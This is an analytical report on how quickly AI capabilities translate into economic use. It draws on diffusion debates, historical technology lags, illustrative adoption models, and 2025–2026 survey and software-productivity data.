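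Epoch AI describes GATE's results as conditional on the model's assumptions, not as Epoch's own forecasts, and considers the numbers much less reliable than the general patterns. One of those patterns is that investors who expect large profits will pay for computing power long before AI earns much, so slow adoption today doesn't necessarily mean slow investment.

### The case for slow diffusion

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put the missing frictions at the center of their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They expect AI to matter as much as electricity did, but gradually. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on the same work, separates four stages and gives an example of each:

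1. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models.
2. Innovation turns them into products, such as an AI code editor.
3. In early adoption, individuals learn to use the products, for instance to make simple apps.
4. In adaptation, a society reorganizes around the technology, perhaps with software tailored to each person.

The last two stages together are diffusion. A research breakthrough directly shortens only the first stage, invention. Suppose, hypothetically, that the four stages take 2, 2, 5 and 10 years, for a total of 19. If AI made invention ten times as fast without changing the other stages, the total would fall only to 17.2 years. The argument therefore doesn't depend on AI progress slowing down. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor explain that many limits on AI are external, so AI can't remove them by improving its own design.

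Safety is one such limit. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about people by predicting their behavior, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend. Most relied on statistical methods that are decades old, partly because simple models are easier to check. Failures can be hard to catch before a tool is in use. One tool for detecting sepsis did well in its maker's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Self-driving cars took more than two decades for a similar reason. Developers could let them drive in harder conditions only after they had proved safe enough in easier ones, whereas an AI can learn chess in hours by playing against itself.

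Regulation often enforces this caution. For example, the US Food and Drug Administration supervises medical devices, and the EU's AI Act sets strict requirements for high-risk uses.

Reorganization can take longer still, because it requires many people to agree. American air traffic control still runs on technology from the middle of the 20th century, although the problems this causes are obvious to everyone. Kapoor's *In 2025, AI Adoption Will Continue to Lag Innovation* gives a smaller example. AI has long been able to transcribe a doctor's conversation with a patient, but a clinic that wants to use it has to catch anything the AI makes up, follow privacy rules, fit the software into its routines and train its staff. Kapoor thinks adoption across the economy might take decades.

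### The strongest replies

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that the most aggressive adopters set the pace of adoption, not the most cautious ones. Hospitals were slow to buy specialized prediction tools, but one study found that 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT in clinical decisions. Doctors can describe a case to a chatbot in ordinary language, without waiting for a committee to approve a contract.

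This is good evidence that early adoption can be fast, but weaker evidence about adaptation. A doctor who asks a chatbot to check a treatment plan still sees each patient and signs each prescription. The hospital needs about as many doctors as before until it changes who does what. That change has to go through the committees, insurers and regulators that the doctor avoided by using the chatbot individually.

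A more fundamental reply is that sufficiently capable AI could do much of the adapting itself. A business doesn't have to redesign its office for each new employee, because the employee learns how the office works. An AI that learned as well as a good employee could do the same, and could write the software to connect itself to old systems.

*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 joint statement in Asterisk, defines "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything top humans can, including learning and adapting, but faster and more cheaply. Both sides expect AI to spread fairly gradually before strong AGI exists. They also accept that the world would not be normal if companies developed and deployed strong AGI within a decade.

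They disagree about whether a company could build such an AI in a lab. Narayanan and Kapoor think it would have to learn from long experience in the real world, which would limit the speed of progress. If they are right, slow deployment delays the capability too, so a forecaster can't treat the dates of capability and deployment separately. But they acknowledge that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

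oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, adds that a gradual start doesn't show that AI will keep following the pattern of earlier technologies. This is a fair objection to relying on history alone, since no earlier technology could help install itself. Even so, the most capable AI would still need legal permission to prescribe drugs, and a clinical trial that follows patients for two years would still take two years. The replies are therefore strongest for work on a computer that needs no license, and weakest for regulated or physical work.

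### Lags from electricity and computers

Electricity is the usual example of a long lag. At the start of the 20th century, a typical factory had one huge steam engine that drove all its machines through overhead shafts and belts. Drawing on the economic historian Paul David's work, Newport recounts in *On the Dynamo and Email* that many owners first replaced the steam engine with an equally large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. The better design, a small motor on each machine, took decades to arrive. Owners could then arrange machines in the order that materials moved through the factory, instead of lining them up along a shaft, as curious-abhinav explains in *AI’s three stage revolution*.

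*The Electric Motor Transition*, from the You On AI Field Guide, gives approximate dates for the adoption of electric motors. Adoption was slow from the 1880s to 1900 and rapid from 1900 to 1920, and large productivity gains came only after 1915, a lag of about 30 years.

The lag was shorter for computers. IBM's personal computer went on sale in 1981, and productivity growth in the United States clearly picked up around 1995, about 14 years later. The lag is much longer if measured from the first business computers in the 1950s. IMF (2025) finds that productivity gains from computing were far larger and came far faster than those from steam, which suggests that societies have become better at using new technology.

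If the lag halved again, AI's lag would be about seven years, but two examples are far too few to establish a trend. They are more useful as a range, and several features of AI suggest its lag will fall toward the shorter end of it. Most people already own a device that can run a chatbot over the internet, whereas factories had to buy motors and wiring. A company can switch to a newer AI model without replacing any equipment. Individuals have also adopted generative AI quickly. About 40% of American adults were using it within two years of the first mass-market product, compared with 20% for personal computers within three years.

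Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a computer cost much more than access to a chatbot and most people used AI for only a small part of their working time. The comparison is therefore better evidence of how quickly people try AI than of how quickly they reorganize their work around it. The Milken Institute's *Architecture Problem* compares most organizations today to the early electric factories, because these organizations have added AI to existing routines without redesigning them.

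### Combining a capability date with a lag

A forecaster who adds a separate deployment delay should use a distribution rather than a single number. The following illustration uses invented figures for one kind of office work. It divides the delay into the time until 10% of eventual users have adopted the AI and the time it takes to spread from there.

Suppose there is a 25% chance that AI can first do the work in 2028, a 50% chance of 2030 and a 25% chance of 2036. The delay until 10% adoption is one, three or eight years, also with chances of 25%, 50% and 25%. If the delay doesn't depend on the capability date, the forecaster adds each delay to each capability year and multiplies their probabilities. The table gives the year in which adoption reaches 10%.

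| AI can do the work in | Delay of 1 year | Delay of 3 years | Delay of 8 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 2029 (6.25%) | 2031 (12.5%) | 2036 (6.25%) |
| 2030 | 2031 (12.5%) | 2033 (25%) | 2038 (12.5%) |
| 2036 | 2037 (6.25%) | 2039 (12.5%) | 2044 (6.25%) |

The median is 2033. From there, adoption usually follows an S-shaped curve, because it spreads slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as only the reluctant remain. A logistic curve describes this:

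share of eventual users = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₅₀)))

t₅₀ is the year adoption reaches 50%, and k is the growth rate. Adoption takes 4.4/k years to rise from 10% to 90%, and it reaches 50% halfway through that period. If electricity took about 20 years to go from 10% to 90%, its k was about 0.22. The next table starts from 10% adoption in 2033.

| Growth rate k | 50% of users | 90% of users |
|---|---|---|
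| 0.22 (roughly electricity) | 2043 | 2053 |
| 0.44 | 2038 | 2043 |
| 0.88 | Mid-2035 | 2038 |

With a k of 0.44, half of the eventual users have adopted the AI by 2038, eight years after the median capability date. There is a 75% chance that AI can do the work by 2035, but averaged over all nine combinations, only about 20% of eventual users would be using it by then.

### When the two distributions are linked

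Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if the lag is equally likely to be short whether AI arrives early or late. There are reasons to think an early arrival would make a short lag more likely, and reasons to think it would make one less likely.

The delay between capability and use could be short if the capability arrives early. If AI can do the work by 2028 because it is improving its own development, it will probably keep getting cheaper and more reliable, and may soon be able to install itself. If the capability arrives late, the reason might be that AI has trouble with unfamiliar situations, which would also slow its adoption.

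The lag before AI is widely used could be longer if the AI arrives early. If it arrived in 2028, there might be too few chips to run it for everyone, and regulators and managers would have had little time to prepare. By 2036, businesses would have spent years using weaker AI, so they might adopt the stronger AI quickly.

The next table uses the same invented distributions but links them as strongly as possible.

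| Assumption | 10% adoption by 2030 | Median | 10% adoption after 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No link | 6% | 2033 | 6% |
| Early arrival, short lag | 25% | 2033 | 25% |
| Early arrival, long lag | 0% | 2033 | 0% |

The median doesn't change, but the chance of very early adoption ranges from zero to one in four. No data can show which link is stronger, so a forecaster should try both.

### Inside and outside AI companies

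None of this delay has to apply to AI research. An AI company can use a new model as soon as it works, often before releasing it. Its staff know how to use AI, they can change their own routines, and few regulations stop them from letting AI write code or run experiments. The AI Futures Project argues that slow diffusion is therefore much less of a concern inside these companies. Research could be almost fully automated while most hospitals and banks still used AI as an assistant.

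A company still has to decide how far to trust AI with its most valuable models, so there is some internal lag, but it is probably closer to months than to decades. Leaving out the wider economy is therefore a reasonable simplification for forecasts of AC or a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR).

Assuming that adoption doesn't affect capability growth becomes less reasonable over longer periods, because slow adoption outside AI developers can reduce the money available for computing power. Suppose a developer spends $100 billion a year on computing power, half from revenue and half from investors, and both amounts triple every year. Its budget grows tenfold in 2.1 years. If slow adoption cuts revenue growth to 1.5-fold a year but investors keep tripling their share, the tenfold increase takes 2.6 years. If investors lose confidence and their contributions also grow only 1.5-fold a year, it takes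 5.7 years.

In this hypothetical case, the loss of revenue alone delays the developer by six months, and the investors' reaction adds another three years. GATE's uncertainty setting doesn't cover such a reaction, because its planner learns from what AI can do. Real investors also look at sales, and they could mistake slow adoption for a sign that AI has stopped improving.

A smaller budget delays research less than it delays chip purchases, because algorithms can keep improving. In the earlier example of a milestone two years away, a sharp slowdown in compute alone added less than a year. The effect also takes time to appear, because developers have already arranged much of the compute they will use in 2027. Weak sales that year would therefore have little effect on a forecast that SAR arrives in 2027, but much more on a forecast that it arrives in the 2030s.

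In the short run, weak demand could even speed up research, because a company with fewer customers can give more of its chips to its researchers. A company might also keep its best model to itself. The joint statement in Asterisk describes rapid, secret improvement of this kind as dangerous and supports getting information about new capabilities to the public quickly. Without that information, outsiders who looked only at adoption figures could see a slowly changing economy and miss that AI research was already moving much faster.

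## How fast AI is being put to use

Recent measures of AI adoption in American workplaces range from 16% to 56%. They differ because some count businesses and others count workers, payments or only daily users. To estimate a deployment lag from them, a forecaster needs to know how fast each is growing and whether people use AI enough to change how much they get done.

### Businesses and workers

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau sends 200,000 businesses a survey asking whether they have used AI in the last two weeks (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The share that had used it rose from 17.3% in early November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. The share was between 17% and 20% from December to early May, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees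 Biggest AI Users* (2026), so most of the increase came later.

Older results aren't comparable with newer ones because the Bureau changed its question. Until November 2025 it asked only about AI used in "producing goods or services", and then it broadened the question to any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that adoption grew by 68% in the year to September 2025 under the old question.

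In these figures, every business counts equally, regardless of size. Among businesses with at least 250 employees, 40.7% use AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI last winter, or 32% when weighted by employment. If the ratio between those shares still holds, firms that use AI now employ about 44% of workers. This roughly agrees with Gallup's August 2026 poll, in which 49% of employees said their organization had adopted AI.

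The highest figure comes from payment records. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) reports that 55.9% of the business customers of Ramp, a company that handles business spending, paid for an AI product in September 2026. *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (St. Louis Fed, 2026) describes this as more than half of all businesses, but Ramp's customers aren't a random sample.

Gallup asks workers how often they use AI. Its *Artificial Intelligence* page has the latest results, and Kemp reports earlier ones in *AI Use at Work Rises* and *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*.

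| US employees who use AI at work | A few times a year or more | A few times a week or more | Daily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2025 | 40% | 19% | 8% |
| August 2025 | 45% | 23% | 10% |
| February 2026 | 50% | 28% | 13% |
| August 2026 | 53% | 32% | 16% |

*How Americans are using AI at work* (O'Brien and Sanders, 2026) reports that 21% of respondents used AI at least occasionally in 2023, when Gallup began asking. That share is now growing slowly, while daily use has doubled in a little over a year.

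On the logistic curve from the last section, the rise in daily use from 10% to 16% in a year corresponds to a growth rate of about 0.54, and the Census figures give about 0.50. Both are more than twice electricity's 0.22. At these rates, use would take eight or nine years to go from 10% to 90%, assuming every worker and business eventually adopts AI.

### Use without much effect on profit

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. It found that 69% of firms use AI, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. The executives themselves used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Even if AI doubled an executive's speed during that time, they would get less than 4% more done in a 40-hour week.

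In surveys by the consulting firm McKinsey, the share of respondents who said AI had contributed anything to their organization's operating profit fell from 39% in 2025 (McKinsey, *The state of AI in 2025*, 2025) to 37% in 2026 (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, *The state of AI in 2026*, 2026). Over the same year, the share of AI-using organizations that were expanding AI across the enterprise rose from 38% to 44%.

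The share of respondents who called AI's effect significant and credited it with at least 5% of operating profit also stayed at about 6%. The flat overall share could hide rising profits, because it counts a company that gains a little the same as one that gains a lot. Although 80% of respondents said AI had made them personally more productive, those gains have not led to a matching rise in reported profits.

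### From code to shipped software

Software is the best place to see where they go, because programmers leave a record of each stage of their work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier, and compared how the two developers' output changed.

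The study covered autocomplete tools, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone on an assigned task. The table adds up their effects. A commit is a saved set of changes, a pull request is a request for colleagues to review changes and merge them into the project, and a release is a version packaged for users.

| Stage | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3x |
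| Files changed | 3.9x |
| Commits | 2.8x |
| Pull requests | 2.5x |
| Projects worked on | 1.5x |
| Releases | 1.3x |

Excluding agents that work alone, AI raised commits by about 140% but releases by only 30%. The usual figure for commits is 180%, which slightly exaggerates the gap because these agents add commits but can't publish releases themselves.

The commit figures also weight each developer's percentage change equally, and occasional programmers gained the most. Agents that work alongside the developer raised commits by 109% on average, but by only 62% for the most active quarter of developers. Weighting the four activity groups by how much they normally produce gives an increase of about 70%.

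Demirer and colleagues explain the losses with a model in which people have to do part of the work at every stage. Their best fit to the autocomplete data amounts to this formula:

growth at a stage = (0.75 × x^(−3) + 0.25)^(−1/3)

Here x is the factor by which output grew at the previous stage. However large x becomes, the result can't exceed 1.59, because the people at that stage have limited capacity. If an AI wrote unlimited code but did nothing else, releases would increase by less than 10% once that code had passed through the five later stages. Agents that work alongside developers raised releases by 20%, which suggests they also help with some of the later stages. The researchers say the model is highly simplified, but it shows why faster coding alone has so little effect on the final product.

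Finished software also needs users. The number of new apps on Apple's App Store rose from 30,000–50,000 a month to about 100,000 a month by April 2026, but the number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly flat. The share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from 79% to 86%. Either the extra apps are worse, or people haven't had time to discover them. The study doesn't cover software that companies build for their own use, the kind that matters most for AI research.

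### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

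Little changed when the company set the goal. Developers produced about 12% more when they first started using AI, and their gains grew as they used it more. Heavy users roughly tripled their output, while light users gained nothing. After excluding changes that affected the whole company, He and colleagues attribute a 1.46-fold increase in output to each developer's own use of AI. The full effect could be anywhere from 1.46-fold to 2.09-fold, because some of the company-wide changes, such as better models and automatic code review, may also have come from AI.

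The company kept its gains by changing how it reviewed code. The number of pull requests tripled, but the number of reviewers rose by only half. The share of pull requests that AI reviewed rose from 19% to 84%, while the share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. Reviewers also commented on far fewer of the pull requests. The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, though this measure wouldn't reveal code that works today but is hard to maintain.

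These results are more consistent with the GitHub study than the headlines suggest. He et al. measured output only up to pull requests. At that stage, output had doubled at the company and risen 2.5-fold on GitHub, but the GitHub gain had shrunk to 1.3-fold by the time developers released their software. Nobody has reported whether the company's customers received twice as many improvements.

The studies disagree about whether gains grow over time because models improve or because users get more practice. Demirer and colleagues followed people who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its release and saw their output jump when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, so they credit better models. A study by He and colleagues found that AI users gained no more than non-users after any of three model releases, but so few developers still worked without AI that the comparison is weak. If better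 models produce the gains, each new one could raise output almost immediately, but if practice does, even an enthusiastic company will lag several months behind the best models.

### Why spending can outrun use

Anthropic's revenue has grown about tenfold a year for several years, while the share of American workers who use AI daily grew only 1.6-fold in the last year. If Anthropic's customer count had grown at the same rate as daily use, each customer would have had to spend about six times as much as a year earlier. Anthropic has also gained customers abroad and from competitors, but spending per person can rise quickly. The software company's monthly bill for Claude Code rose 20-fold between July 2025 and April 2026, from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests per developer rose 1.7-fold.

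At that price, one developer brings in as much revenue as 43 people with $20-a-month subscriptions. AI companies can therefore grow very fast by selling much more to a small group of programmers, even if most workers hardly use AI. The tool may also be worth its price to the customer. If a developer costs $15,000 a month, $856 is less than 6% of that, so the tool pays for itself if it makes the developer's work 6% more valuable.

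Revenue also started small. OpenAI and Anthropic together reached $100 billion a year in July 2026, less than 0.1% of the world economy. Two more years of tenfold annual growth would bring that total to almost a tenth of the world economy, and shallow use couldn't support so much spending. Revenue growth will therefore have to slow soon unless many more people start using AI heavily. In an early sign of limits, about 20% of respondents to McKinsey's survey said that operating costs had held back their organization's use of AI.

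In estimates of deployment lag, revenue is most useful as a measure of how much customers will pay for AI before they can prove a benefit, but it can't show how many kinds of work AI has changed.

### What economists expect

The most detailed survey on the subject, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), asked 69 economists to forecast AI's abilities and the economy separately. It described three levels AI might reach by the end of 2030 and told respondents to judge what AI could do, not how widely people would use it. An ability counted only if AI could perform it as cheaply and reliably as a person.

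| AI in 2030 | Example | Average probability | Growth, 2045–2049 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | Does half of one-day freelance programming jobs | 38.6% | |
| Moderate progress | Does almost all five-day freelance programming jobs | 47.4% | |
| Rapid progress | Surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks | 14.0% | 3.5% a year |
| Overall forecast | | | 2.5% a year |

The economists' median forecast for growth between 2025 and 2029 was also 2.5%, barely above the recent average of 2.4%, even though they gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid AI progress. Their reasons, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary (also titled *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*), include the decades that earlier technologies took to raise productivity, shortages of energy and chips, and an aging population.

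A long deployment lag explains only part of the economists' low forecast. By 2045, AI that surpassed people in 2030 would have been available for about 15 years, slightly longer than personal computers took to raise American productivity, yet the economists expected it to add only one percentage point to annual growth. AI experts expected 5.3% growth in the same scenario, and Epoch AI's GATE model gives more than 20% when AI can do just 30% of tasks. The main disagreement is about how very capable AI would affect an economy that uses it. When Karger and colleagues analyzed why the experts' long-run forecasts differed, they also found that views about economic effects mattered more than views about the speed of AI progress.

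The survey closed in February 2026, before METR's report on Anthropic, so some respondents might now put the probability of rapid progress above 14%. But even if that probability rose to 50%, and growth without rapid progress averaged about 2.4%, the average growth forecast for 2045–2049 would rise only from about 2.5% to 3%.

### The lag for different kinds of work

Gallup's figures by industry allow a rough estimate of how far some kinds of work lag behind others. The next table assumes that daily use in every industry grows at the national rate of 0.54 and could eventually reach all workers.

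| Industry | Daily AI users, August 2026 | Half of workers use AI daily by | Years after ChatGPT's release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | 44% | Early 2027 | 4 |
| Finance | 29% | Spring 2028 | 5½ |
| Professional services | 24% | Late 2028 | 6 |
| Slowest industry | 8% | Early 2031 | 8 |

The slowest industry is about four years behind the technology industry. These lags are in how often individuals use AI, and organizations take longer to get more done with it. The software company took ten months to double its pull requests, even with eager managers and no limit on AI spending. In its older code, AI's effect was small and might have been zero. The surveys don't yet provide a way to estimate the lag for company profits, because the share stayed at 37% to 39% and there is no upward trend to extend.

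Executives' expectations are a poor guide to how AI will change their workforce. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, about twice as many respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce as later reported that it had. Businesses have become better at predicting whether they will use AI, which is easier to plan than reorganizing around it. According to TechInformed's summary of a US Bureau of Economic Analysis paper, just over 20% expected in late 2025 to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were.

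More capable AI could spread faster than any of these figures imply, because businesses can switch models without replacing equipment. Coding agents appeared in early 2025, and *Agentic Much?* (2026) estimates that 16% to 23% of the 129,134 GitHub projects it covers had already adopted them. Part of the loss between writing code and releasing software came from work people still had to do, such as reviewing code and preparing releases. An AI that did this work reliably would remove those bottlenecks, but data on less reliable tools can't show how quickly companies would let it do so.

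The software company could let AI approve some changes without human review because a faulty change is usually easy to reverse and no law requires a person to approve it. A hospital or an airline has neither advantage, so it would probably take longer to give AI the final decision.
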